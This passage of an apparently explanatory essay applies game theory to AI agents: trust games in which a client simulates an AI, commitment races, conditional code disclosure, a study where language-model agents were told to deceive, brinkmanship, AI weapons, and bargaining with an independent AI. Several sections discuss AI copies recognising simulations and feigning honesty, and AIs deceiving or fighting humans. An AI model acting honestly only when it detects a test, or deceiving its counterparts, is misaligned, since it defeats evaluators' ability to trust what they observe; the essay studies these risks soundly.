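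In equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy. Let *d* be the chance that the AI betrays the client and *s* the chance that the client simulates the AI. Trusting blindly gives the client (1 − *d*) − *d*, or 1 − 2*d*. Simulating gives her (1 − *d*) − 0.1, because she avoids every betrayal. These are equal at *d* = 0.1. The company gets 1 from an honest AI and 2(1 − *s*) from a dishonest one, which are equal at *s* = 0.5. So the AI is honest 90 per cent of the time and the client simulates half the time. The client's expected payoff is 0.8 and the company's is 1, instead of 0 each. In a hundred such encounters, the client would be betrayed about five times and would detect a planned betrayal about five times.

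If the simulation costs 0.3, the AI cooperates only 70 per cent of the time, yet the client still simulates half the time. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in general, changing the cost between certain break points alters the simulated side's behaviour but not the simulator's. How often the client simulates depends on how much the company gains from betrayal. If betrayal paid 10 instead of 2, she would have to simulate 90 per cent of the time.

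Refusal is also still an equilibrium. If she expects the AI to betray her at least 90 per cent of the time, she would gain no more from simulating it than the 0.1 she gives up to do so, so she refuses without simulating it. The company then gains nothing by making the AI honest, because nobody will find out. Two governments with a long history of mistrust could stay in this position even if each offered the other full access to its software.

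### When the copy can't reproduce the dice

The calculation assumed that the copy shows the AI's exact action. An AI could instead randomise its choice using a source outside its code, such as noise in a physical device. A copy would then reveal the AI's mixed strategy, which is the probability of each action, but not which action it will take. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues found that such randomness eliminates the gain in the plain trust game.

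Suppose the company plans to install an AI that always honours the client's trust. It would earn more from an AI that does so 99 per cent of the time, and a client who learned that figure would still expect 0.98 from trusting. The company could keep lowering the rate to 55 per cent, where the client expects 0.1 from trusting, just enough to cover the cost of the simulation. But once she has spent that 0.1 she can't get it back, so she will trust any AI that honours her trust at least half the time, and the company can lower the rate to 50 per cent. A client who foresees this expects to spend 0.1 and gain nothing, so she doesn't run the simulation and refuses to trust the AI.

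The client again gains from being able to simulate the AI if she also has the option of partial trust. In the example that Kovařík and colleagues use, full trust earns each side $20,000 if the AI keeps faith, but betrayal costs the client $100,000. Partial trust, where she puts her money somewhere safer, earns each side $10,000 if the AI keeps faith, and betrayal costs her only $25,000. The company can now lower the chance that its AI keeps faith only to about 88 per cent, because below that a client who has simulated the AI switches to the safer option and the company earns less. If simulation costs $2,000, the client gains about $3,400 on average.

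Partial trust works only if the AI can't tell how far its client is trusting it. A country that gave up its missiles in stages would be partially trusting its opponent, but the opponent could usually tell how far it was trusted by counting the missiles that were left.

Kovařík and colleagues also prove that this kind of simulation can't make both sides better off in any game where the AI sees the other side's move before acting and never chooses a response that is worse for both sides than some alternative. Retaliation is often such a response, so the theorem doesn't cover a missile system whose fire would start a war that its own side also wants to avoid.

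### Who loses from openness

In a pure contest, where one side's gain is the other's loss, being able to simulate the opponent can only help. Someone who can run an exact copy of a rock-paper-scissors program can win every game. A captain with a copy of the missile system could search for an approach on which it never fires.

Openness can hurt both sides when cooperation depends on a secret. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a joint venture that would earn two partners 100 each, after which the second partner locks up the profits with a password. If the first can easily simulate the second and learn the password, he will steal the money. The second partner foresees this and refuses the venture, so each misses out on 100. Choosing the password at random helps if the simulation can't reproduce the random draw, because the first partner then can't learn the password from it.

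In chicken, the driver who simulates the other loses. Suppose driver A always runs a copy of driver B's software and then makes the best reply. B's programmers can write "go straight, whatever happens". A sees this when it runs the copy, so it swerves and gets −1 while B gets 1. Being readable lets B commit visibly, like a driver who throws out the steering wheel in full view. Kovařík and colleagues confirm that if someone pays A to simulate, the outcome in which B swerves stops being an equilibrium.

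A disclosure can steer an opponent without any threat. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) considers a cautious player who judges each move by the worst that could follow. In its example, the other player truthfully reveals how it would respond to a move the cautious player has been avoiding. Because this rules out the feared result, the cautious player makes the move, and the other player's payoff rises from 2 to 3.

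### The race to commit first

Driver A can respond by committing to go straight before looking at B's code, but B's programmers can reason the same way. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who judge actions purely by their consequences are under constant pressure to commit early. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in, and will itself give in to any credible threat it learns about. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns of the other's commitment.

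An AI that simulates its opponent early in its deliberations may discover the opponent's commitment and adapt to it, even before the opponent has acted. Thinking longer and learning more can then put the AI at a disadvantage, although they normally improve decisions.

The danger is that both sides commit without knowing what the other has committed to. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying but use different formulas for a fair division. Say there are 100 units to divide, and one AI will fight if it is left with less than 55, while the other will fight if it is left with less than 50. Neither demand looks outrageous, but they add up to 105. When the AIs meet years later, they go to war, even though neither would have thought the 5-unit difference worth fighting over.

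*The Commitment Races problem* argues that even an intelligent system could fail to foresee this danger, because the pressure to commit early makes it commit before it has thought the matter through. Brutal threats are fairly rare among people, but the paper argues that this may not hold for AIs, because an AI could bind itself just by altering its code and might care less about its reputation. Kokotajlo wasn't certain that the problem would be a big one.

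*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a reply posted in April 2025, proposed that a superintelligent AI (ASI) could protect itself by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and now claimed only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating to disaster. A compulsory delay before any commitment takes effect might also help, because each side could see the other's commitment and withdraw its own, but both sides would first have to agree to the delay.

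The race matters most for AIs that can bind themselves irrevocably and prove it. If an owner can rewrite an AI's code, the AI's commitments are no firmer than the house buyer's bet, and opponents who know this will give them less weight. The race is therefore more worrying for an independent AI that controls its own code than for a delegate whose owner can step in.

### Disclosure on conditions

Openness looks less dangerous if an agent can choose what to reveal and to whom. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) starts with two countries disputing territory. One country has an army that may be strong or weak, and a vulnerable point that its rival could attack if the rival knew the location.

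Suppose the army is in fact strong enough to win 70 per cent of the time, and that each side would lose a tenth of the territory's value by fighting. The strong country expects 0.6 of that value from war and its rival expects 0.2, so both would prefer a 70:30 split. But if the rival thinks the army is probably weak, it offers less, and they fight. Inspectors could prove the army's strength, but they would also find the weak point. If an attack there would reduce the strong country's payoff by 0.3, opening its bases would leave it with 0.4 even after a 70:30 deal, so it does better to keep the inspectors out and fight.

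DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is a program that reveals the secret only to a program that will disclose in return and keep to the agreed split. It withholds the secret from any other program and punishes it. They prove that such programs can sustain any efficient agreement that leaves each side at least as well off as it would be under punishment. So that this doesn't require the programs to have identical code, they adapt Oesterheld's method, in which a program cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program. A program can still gain slightly by cheating, by at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game if the probability is 0.01.

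This is a good answer to the objection that a readable agent will be exploited, because the agent reveals its weak point only to a program that won't attack it. It only partly resolves the commitment race. Each side has less need to commit first if its commitment depends on the other's, but both programs must still aim for the same split. If one demands 55 and the other 50, they will punish each other as before. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that developers would have to coordinate on a target or make their programs flexible about it.

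The other difficulty is proving that the published code is the code the agent actually runs. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that schemes based on reading code have problems when the reader can't see all of it or the owner can change it afterwards. The code may also contain secrets that the agent wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest sending copies of both agents into a sealed computing environment, where they inspect each other and report only the agreed results. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the environment deletes its contents.

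They wrote in 2023 that no existing AI system or human institution had the necessary transparency and powers of commitment. Meanwhile, commercial agents are moving towards dealing with strangers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents on the open internet that deal with unknown counterparties under no common authority. In that setting, there is no obvious party to certify that an agent runs the code it has shown.

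### Language models reading code

Researchers have only recently tested whether language models can use an opponent's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the source code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the programs to check the predictions.

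The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and disguised the programs' names. It still scored 84.2 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code, so it wasn't relying only on the labels of famous strategies. Asking a model to reason step by step improved accuracy considerably. Mistral Small, a much weaker model, rose from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent on the original code. Programs that used randomness were harder to classify. Newer models have overtaken all those tested and would probably do better.

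These scores provide little information about threats, though, because the test shows how a program treats opponents who comply but not how it responds to defiance. "Always cooperate" and "cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move" get the same label because both cooperate with a cooperator. Against a defector, the first keeps cooperating while the second retaliates.

In a further experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. Each contest lasted ten stages, and between stages the agents could read the program their opponent had just used. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times in the prisoner's dilemma and again in a game about collecting coins on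 a grid.

The deceptive agents wrote misleading code but didn't substantially outscore their opponents. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two kinds. When the researchers used the scores to model a population in which successful types spread, the pure score-maximisers took over in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperators and populations of deceivers were both stable. Openness therefore didn't reliably favour honesty. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite earlier work in which learning agents that were transparent to each other failed to settle on cooperation.

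The agents' programs inspected the opponent's code during play most in the first stage and far less after that. Instead, the agents read the code between stages and adjusted their own programs. A language model acting as judge found that only 9.9 per cent of later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous one.

Everything in these experiments was visible except the language model that wrote the programs. This suggests a practical compromise in which an AI whose goals can't be read from its weights gives other parties a short program they can check. The program makes the AI predictable only until the AI can replace it, and Kimi K2 could replace its program after every stage.

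### Copies that recognise a test

A simulation is useful only if the copy behaves as the original would. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the AI can't detect whether it is in a simulation, or can't act on that. They warn that this may become difficult to ensure as situations get more complicated and AI systems more capable. DiGiovanni and Clifton hide from each program how deep it is in the chain of simulations, because a program with this information could cooperate in simulations and defect in the real game.

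Suppose that in the trust game, the copy of a dishonest AI has probability *r* of recognising the test and pretending to be honest. Simulating then catches only a fraction 1 − *r* of betrayals. By the same calculation as before, the betrayal rate rises from 0.1 to 0.1/(1 − *r*) and the simulation rate from 0.5 to 0.5/(1 − *r*).

| Chance of recognising the test (*r*) | AI keeps faith | Client simulates | Client's payoff |
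|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 87% | 67% | 0.73 |
| 0.40 | 83% | 83% | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 80% | 100% | 0.60 |

The client's payoff falls slowly as the recognition rate *r* rises, then collapses when *r* passes one-half. Above that threshold, a dishonest AI earns the company more than the 1 it would get from keeping faith, even if every client runs the copy, so the client goes back to refusing. The threshold equals the company's payoff from keeping faith divided by its payoff from betrayal. If betrayal paid 10, a recognition rate just above 10 per cent would be enough to make the client refuse.

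A rate of recognizing tests that is harmless in a small commercial deal could make simulation useless in a crisis, where an AI system's temptation to betray is much greater. The system is also likely to recognize a simulated crisis more often than a simulated everyday task, so a rate measured on everyday tasks can't simply be applied to a crisis. A test of a payment-terms negotiation can look exactly like a real one, but a convincing test of a nuclear crisis needs days of consistent news, intelligence reports and messages from allies.

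Running more copies helps if each run can independently expose a dishonest AI. With *r* at 0.8, a dishonest AI would pass ten runs only about 11 per cent of the time, which makes simulation worthwhile again if the extra runs cost almost nothing. But if the copies recognise the test from a flaw in the scenario, such as an implausible date, they will tend to recognise it in every run. A thousand runs would then be little better than one, and could make the client far too confident.

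An AI that recognizes a test can also look more dangerous than it is. If it treats an exercise as a game, it may fire freely there but hold back when real ships are in the strait. An opponent who assumed it would behave the same way in both would overestimate both *p* and *q*, and might attack a system that would have left it alone.

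## Randomised moves and risks left to chance

If an AI system's program makes some choices at random, an opponent with a perfect copy of it may still not know what the system will do next. In a standoff, randomising can hide a move. It can also reduce a threat that would otherwise be too terrible to make, by turning certain harm into a risk of harm. Unlike the madman strategy, neither use requires anyone to seem irrational.

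### Guards and bluffers

A guard can watch only one of two warehouses each night. The first holds goods worth 3 and the second goods worth 1. A thief takes everything in the warehouse he picks if it is unwatched, and nothing if he meets the guard. If the guard always watches the first warehouse, the thief takes 1 from the second every night. If the guard alternates, the thief soon spots the pattern and averages 2 a night.

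The guard does best by watching the first warehouse three nights in four, picking the nights at random. The thief then averages 0.75 at either warehouse, because he has a 1/4 chance of getting 3 at the first and a 3/4 chance of getting 1 at the second. The guard could announce the odds of this mixed strategy without helping the thief.

But a thief who could see each night's draw would average 1.5. Schelling pointed out that the method of choosing, the record of the choice and any preparations for it have to stay out of the adversary's reach. A rota pinned up in the guardroom would ruin the scheme. The same would happen with an AI system if a spy could copy its program along with its random seed, the number from which a computer generates its apparently random choices.

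Poker players bluff for the same reason. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and a player bets another $100. Her opponent must pay $100 to call. If a third of her bets are bluffs, calling wins him the $200 in the pot one time in three and loses him $100 the other two times, which averages zero, the same as folding. He therefore can't profit even if he knows exactly how often she bluffs. If she bluffed less often, he could gain by always folding, and if she bluffed more often, he could gain by always calling.

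In these contests, one side's gain is the other's loss. Schelling argued that in other situations a player often cares more that the other side anticipates his behaviour correctly. A commander in a limited war may want the enemy to know which targets he will leave alone but not when he will attack the rest, so he can make those limits clear and send his aircraft at random times.

### Committing to a mixture

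Announcing the odds can also influence what the other side does. Lecture slides from Duke University give the example of a police officer who chooses where to patrol and a vandal who chooses where to strike. The slightly simplified version below lists the officer's payoff first. Whatever the vandal does, the officer prefers patrolling the docks to patrolling the park, and he would much rather the vandal went to the docks. The vandal only wants to avoid the officer.

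| | Vandal goes to the park | Vandal goes to the docks |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer patrols the docks** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Officer patrols the park** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the officer can't commit himself, he patrols the docks, because he gets 2 rather than 1 if the vandal goes to the park, and 4 rather than 3 if the vandal goes to the docks. The vandal expects this and goes to the park, so the officer gets 2. If the officer commits to patrolling the park, the vandal goes to the docks and the officer gets 3.

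The officer can do better still by committing to toss a fair coin each night to decide where to patrol. The vandal then expects 0.5 wherever he goes. If the vandal chooses the docks, the officer gets 4 half the time and 3 the other half, an average of 3.5. The officer can also break the tie himself by patrolling the park on 51 per cent of nights, which makes the docks slightly better for the vandal and still gives the officer an average of 3.49.

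The vandal now knows the officer's policy but not where the officer will be tonight. But the officer needs something to hold him to the coin, because once the vandal is heading for the docks, the officer would rather be there too, where he gets 4 instead of 3. If the vandal suspects that the officer will ignore the coin and always patrol the docks, the vandal goes back to the park.

Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a firm that gains by fixing its output before its rival does. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that, with two players, a computer can efficiently find the best mixture of moves to commit to. An AI system could therefore plausibly calculate and announce one.

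The other side also has to believe the announced odds. A vandal who could only observe past patrols would need about 10,000 nights to tell a 51 per cent rate from an even split with reasonable confidence. At 60 per cent he would need about 100 nights, and the officer's average would fall by only about a tenth of a point, to 3.4. If the vandal could read the program that made the choice, and it was the one actually in use, he wouldn't have to wait.

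### A threat to fire one time in ten

Leaving punishment to chance can also reduce the expected loss when a threat fails. In the disputed strait, a captain gained 10 by entering unpunished and lost 90 if the missile system fired on him. If staying out was safe, any chance of punishment above 0.10 deterred him. Suppose the system's owner gains 10 if the captain stays out, gets nothing if he enters unpunished, and also loses 90 if the system fires, because firing starts a war.

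Threatening certain destruction is safe for the owner only if the threat always works, and Schelling listed several ways a threat can fail. The owner may have misjudged what the captain wants, or the captain may not have received the warning or may be unable to turn back. Suppose one captain in five enters for such a reason. If the system always fires on intruders, the owner expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10, which is worse than making no threat. If it fires on just over one intruder in ten, it deters the same four in five captains and the owner expects about 6.2. Any rate between 0.10 and about 0.44 is better for the owner than no threat.

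This assumes that one captain in five will enter no matter what the rate is, which Schelling acknowledged was rather special. If some captains are bolder than others, a higher rate deters more of them, and the lowest workable rate may not be the best.

A lower rate of firing on intruders can also reduce accidents. Schelling compared a threat that goes off by mistake to a watchdog that bites passers-by as well as trespassers. Suppose every captain will stay out if that is the better choice, but the system mistakenly fires on obedient ships a fifth as often as it fires on intruders. A rate just above 0.12 is then enough to deter, and the owner's expected payoff is about 7.6. If the system fired on every intruder, its mistakes alone would reduce that payoff to −10.

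In this model, a one-in-ten chance of destruction has the same effect as a guaranteed punishment a tenth as large. This helps an owner who has only one very large weapon. Unlike the guard, he gains nothing by hiding the draw, and he needs the captain to know the odds fairly well.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling observed that someone who says he may act also admits that he may not, and invites his opponent to guess which the threatener would prefer. If an owner says that he *may* fire and the decision is still his, the captain can guess that the owner won't, because firing would start a war he doesn't want.

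Schelling's solution was a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the final decision is partly outside the threatener's control. In one example, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who floors the accelerator and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver doesn't have to convince the hitchhiker that he wants to die, because at that speed he might crash by accident. If the car were safe below sixty and certain to crash at sixty, he would have no credible threat, because he would never choose to go that fast.

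Schelling imagined the purest version of a risk left to chance as a little black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, with odds that both sides know, and starts a total war if the wrong number comes up. Whoever set the wheel going can't stop it until the other side meets the demand. In real crises, the element of chance can come from false alarms, panicking officers and garbled messages. Even in an orderly government, a hurried decision may depend on who happens to be in the room.

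*Brinkmanship* means deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster to make the other side give way first. Schelling pictured the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom, rather than the cliff edge people often imagine, where someone can stand firmly and decide whether to jump. Anyone on the slope may slip despite their best efforts and drag down whoever is roped to them. Neither the climbers nor the onlookers can be sure how great the risk is at any point.

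Thomas Schelling concluded that it may make sense to keep an enemy guessing, as long as the enemy isn't guessing about one's motives. This matters when the owner of an AI weapon announces that even its designers can't tell what it will do. If the owner can switch it off at any time, the other side will ask whether he wants a war, and his uncertainty about the weapon adds little to the threat. If he can't switch it off, the risk is real for both sides.

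### Ten rounds at 2 per cent

Suppose each round of a crisis carries a 2 per cent risk of disaster. The chance of getting through ten rounds is 0.98 to the power of ten, or about 0.82, so the chance of disaster is about 18 per cent.

| Rounds | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 35 | 51% |

The 18 per cent risk builds up over ten rounds, so a government never has to accept it all at once. Suppose the government's loss is 10 if it concedes, 200 if there is a disaster and zero if it wins. If *w* is the chance that the other side gives way during the next round, holding on for that round and then conceding if necessary has an expected loss of 0.02 × 200 + 0.98 × (1 − *w*) × 10. This is less than the loss from conceding now when *w* is above about 0.39. The calculation is the same in the eleventh round as in the first, because the government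 can't undo the risks it has already taken. A government that would have refused an 18 per cent risk at the start, with an expected loss of about 37, can therefore end up taking it through ten decisions that each looked sensible.

It should become more pessimistic about *w*, since an opponent who has held on for ten rounds is probably stubborn. But it has little reason to decide the risk was imaginary. Schelling compared getting through such rounds to surviving a turn at Russian roulette, which doesn't show that the game is safe. If a government at first thought the 2 per cent risk and no risk equally likely, ten quiet rounds should lower its belief in the risk only from 50 to 45 per cent.

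Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defined a state's *resolve* as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike it would run to prevail. With these payoffs, resolve is 10 divided by 200, or 5 per cent. A government that knew from the start that winning would take three rounds, with a total risk of nearly 6 per cent, would concede at once. If both sides knew which of them had more resolve, the less resolute side would never start a crisis, because it would lose. Brinkmanship crises therefore occur only when the sides are uncertain which of them has more resolve. For example, if each side thinks it is probably the more resolute, both may escalate because each expects the other to back down.

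Reducing the harm a disaster would do can make it more likely. If missile defences halved that harm to 100, the government's resolve would double to 10 per cent and it could press harder. Powell concluded that, for this reason, American missile defences would probably raise the risk of nuclear weapons striking the United States unless the defences were extremely effective.

Critics have objected that leaders in real crises are very reluctant to run risks. Powell replied that the theory doesn't require them to be eager, only to be even more reluctant to back down. He cited the historian Marc Trachtenberg's work on the Cuban missile crisis. Trachtenberg found that leading officials thought nuclear war could come without a deliberate decision by either side, accepted some risk of it, and consciously used that risk to limit Soviet options. The same risk may also frighten one leader much more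 than another. According to McDermott, how chance becomes leverage depends on individual differences in risk tolerance, emotional self-control and resilience.

The size of the risk can depend on how the two sides fight. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, assumes that nuclear escalation remains a danger for as long as a conventional war lasts, and that evenly matched armies fight longest. In his model, conventional fighting ends at a rate of α divided by *v*(1 − *v*), where *v* is the defender's chance of winning and α sets the pace of the war. Nuclear war begins at a rate of *n*. If α is 1 and *n* is 0.2, an even contest has a 4.8 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, compared with 1.8 per cent when the defender has a 90 per cent chance of winning.

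The risk of escalation threatens the defender as well as the attacker, so it can make the defender less willing to fight and its threat less believable. It also gives each side a reason to end a war quickly. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, found that a challenger uses less military power when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. Schram argues that this restraint doesn't fit the Soviet Union's swift crushing of the Hungarian Revolution in 1956, and that Moscow may have used so much force partly to shorten a dangerous period. An AI system that correctly accounted for the risk of escalation might therefore attack with more force.

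### A war too hard to foresee

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, has suggested that AI-directed weapons could deter war because nobody could predict how a battle between them would end. In a public interview transcribed in the Milken Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2025), he imagined two opponents with a million drones each. No human could plan a battle on that scale, so both sides would use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Schmidt thought the outcomes would be "so unpredictable that it would serve as a deterrent", though he added that his view might be naive.

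Schmidt argued further, in the All-In podcast episode *Eric Schmidt on AI, the Battle with China*, that military planners today count the weapons on each side and work out what each side could do with them. They couldn't count or even see a battle plan that the other side's AI had learned.

This deters only if neither side can foresee the other's plan, both know that, and knowing it makes both expect too little from fighting. The first condition is plausible, but the last doesn't follow from it. Suppose two countries each hold half of a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20 and give the winner everything. If both put their chance of winning at 50 per cent, they are as unsure as they can be about who would win, but each expects only 30 from war, so neither attacks and each keeps its 50. If each thinks its own plan gives it a 75 per cent chance, each expects 55 and both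 prefer war. They can't both be right, but counting drones would no longer settle who is likely to win, because the outcome also depends on plans that the other side can't foresee.

Reinforcement learning could easily encourage optimism despite this uncertainty, because each side would watch its own system win thousands of simulated battles against a guess at the enemy's plan. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes early "hype periods" when people think a technology works better than it does and stop looking for its errors. Uncertainty about AI could also make decision-makers more careful, and a cautious government might assume the worst. Horowitz says there isn't yet enough evidence about AI in nuclear systems to judge its effect on stability. Powell's account of brinkmanship is also a problem for Schmidt, because in it crises arise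 from uncertainty about which side will prevail.

One of the All-In hosts suggested that the drones would destroy one another and whoever had some left would win. Schmidt replied that war has no winners, because a battle on that scale would destroy the entire infrastructure of both sides. This argument is stronger, but it no longer depends on unpredictability. If each country lost 60 in a war instead of 20, even a country certain of victory would expect only 40 from fighting, so it would keep its 50. Both countries would stay at peace because they could predict that war would ruin them.

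A side that is unsure of its enemy's plan is also unsure whether the enemy is about to attack. Schelling described a man who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. In the deterrence threshold, the hidden plan raises *q*, the chance of harm after restraint, as well as *p*. Speed makes this worse. Schmidt told the Milken Institute audience that the time between spotting a target and shooting at it was falling from minutes to seconds. He also said a senior Pentagon official worried that so much weaponry overhead would be "sort of destabilizing" for deterrence.

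In *AI & Drones*, a later interview in Noema, Schmidt warned of an "asymmetry of restraint", in which a side whose drones need human permission for every shot risks losing to a side whose drones don't. He doubted that democracies could keep requiring that permission for long. This gives both sides a reason to remove the people who might notice a mistake.

### Doubt about a first strike

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, makes a narrower case for uncertainty. Many analysts fear that AI will find an enemy's hidden missiles and submarines so reliably that a state could destroy them all before the enemy could retaliate. Schmidt shares this fear, and told Noema that as AI gets better at finding these weapons, the assumption behind nuclear deterrence "disintegrates".

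Geist, in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, argues that AI could greatly affect strategic stability even if it doesn't leave retaliatory forces vulnerable. Karadeniz (2025), reviewing the book, explains that Geist thinks total awareness is unattainable because of the limits of reasoning under uncertainty. "Fog-of-war machines", which combine AI-generated fakes with false radio and radar signals, could also make hidden forces harder to find. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist's view with that of Dan Hendrycks, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who think the prospect of a rival developing superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming strike.

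Simple arithmetic supports Geist. Suppose a country hides 100 missile launchers and an attacker has a 97 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the rest. The attacker's chance of destroying all of them is less than 5 per cent. Even at 99 per cent per launcher, it is only about 37 per cent, and a single surviving missile could destroy a city. An overconfident attacker would therefore have to believe that its attack was almost perfect, whereas in the territorial war it needed only to believe that it had the advantage.

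Deception could, however, persuade an attacker that it can destroy all the launchers. If decoys and false signals convinced it that it had a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each of a hundred launchers, it would put its chance of destroying them all at about 90 per cent, however many were really safe. So the defender wants the attacker to distrust its own sensors, and a convincing fake may make it trust them more. The launchers' chances of survival also need to be independent. If one breakthrough revealed every launcher at once, hiding a hundred of them would be little safer than hiding one.

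The defender's confidence that its forces would survive an attack may matter most. Horowitz argues that nuclear states with more of this confidence are less likely to use AI in ways that could escalate a conflict at machine speed. A government that doubts its forces would survive has more reason to automate its response, even if its enemy is just as unsure that it could destroy them.

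## Uncertainty about what the AI wants

People facing an independent AI may not know what it wants or how much damage it would accept to get it. This uncertainty can start a fight even when there is a deal both sides would have preferred. A country that hides its missile launchers faces less of this uncertainty, because it at least knows what its enemy would like to destroy.

### The bargaining range

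War destroys things that both sides value, so both would have done better to agree at the start on whatever settlement the war ends in. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treated their failure to do so as the puzzle that any explanation of war has to solve.

In one example, two people are dividing $100, and either can start a fight. Fighting costs each person $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum, so it is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Both would rather accept any split that gives each at least $31 than fight.

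More generally, suppose the thing in dispute is worth 1, A's chance of winning a fight is *v*, and fighting causes losses of *a* to A and *b* to B. A then expects *v* − *a* from fighting, and B expects 1 − *v* − *b*. Both prefer a deal to fighting if A's share lies between *v* − *a* and *v* + *b*. That interval is the *bargaining range*, and its width, *a* + *b*, is the combined loss from fighting.

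A conflict of interests therefore doesn't explain a war, and neither does each side's expectation of gaining something by it. An explanation has to show what kept the two sides from finding a deal within the bargaining range, or from trusting each other to keep it. Fearon found two explanations that do this. A side may have private information, such as how much a fight would hurt it, and a reason to lie about it. Or a side may be unable to commit to the deal. He was less convinced by a third explanation, that some things can't be divided, because the sides can usually take turns, draw lots or pay compensation. He noted that Mafia families apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

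The result also assumes that neither side likes all-or-nothing gambles. Fearon doubted that many leaders had ever liked them, with Hitler a possible exception. Nobody has a comparable historical record for judging whether AI systems do.

### One offer to an AI of unknown type

Suppose that a government and an independent AI both want a group of data centres worth 1, and each would have a 50% chance of winning a fight over them. Fighting would cost the government 0.1. It would cost the AI either 0.05 or 0.30, and only the AI knows which. The government makes a single offer, and the AI accepts it or fights. The AI acts on its costs, so it doesn't refuse a good offer out of stubbornness.

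The government expects 0.40 from a fight. The AI expects 0.45 if its costs are low and 0.20 if they are high. The AI will accept an offer of 0.45 in either case, which leaves the government with 0.55. If the government offers 0.20, the AI will accept if its costs are high, leaving the government with 0.80, but will fight if its costs are low.

If the government assigns probability *h* to high costs, the risky offer is worth 0.80*h* + 0.40(1 − *h*), or 0.40 + 0.40*h*. This is more than 0.55 when *h* is above 0.375.

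| Chance of high costs (*h*) | Value of offering 0.45 | Value of offering 0.20 | Better offer | Chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0% |
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0% |
| 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 40% |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 10% |

Once the government gambles, a fight follows whenever it is wrong about the AI. The chance of a fight jumps from zero to about 60 per cent as *h* passes the threshold of 0.375, then falls as *h* rises further and the government's guess becomes safer. A government that thinks *h* is 0.10 can be wrong by a wide margin and still make the same offer. Near the threshold, an error of a few percentage points determines whether it risks a war.

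Both sides in this example agree that each would win half the time, but doubt about the other side's costs of fighting can still lead to war. Fearon used a similar model to argue against the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who had claimed that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength.

The threshold depends on how much fighting would cost the government and on how much the two types of AI differ. If fighting cost the government 0.30, it would make the risky offer only when *h* was above about 0.58. If instead only the high-cost AI's costs changed, from 0.30 to 0.10, the risky offer would have to rise to 0.40 and the threshold to 0.75. So a developer who narrowed the range of things an AI might want could make a fight less likely, even if nobody could tell where in that range the AI fell.

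The government would learn nothing if the AI announced its own costs, because both types would claim low costs. A high-cost AI that passed for a low-cost one would get 0.45 instead of 0.20. Fearon proved that free announcements change neither the demand nor the risk of war when the side making the demand doesn't randomise.

He found the same problem in July 1914. The Russian foreign minister truthfully told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. But German leaders knew that Russia would say this whether or not it meant to fight, and one of them had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

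### Goldstein's case for pessimism

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI systems that reason strategically, have roughly human-level power and have goals that conflict with ours. He leaves out far stronger systems, which would have as little reason to bargain with us as we have to bargain with ants. For the systems he does consider, he thinks the usual causes of war would be especially strong.

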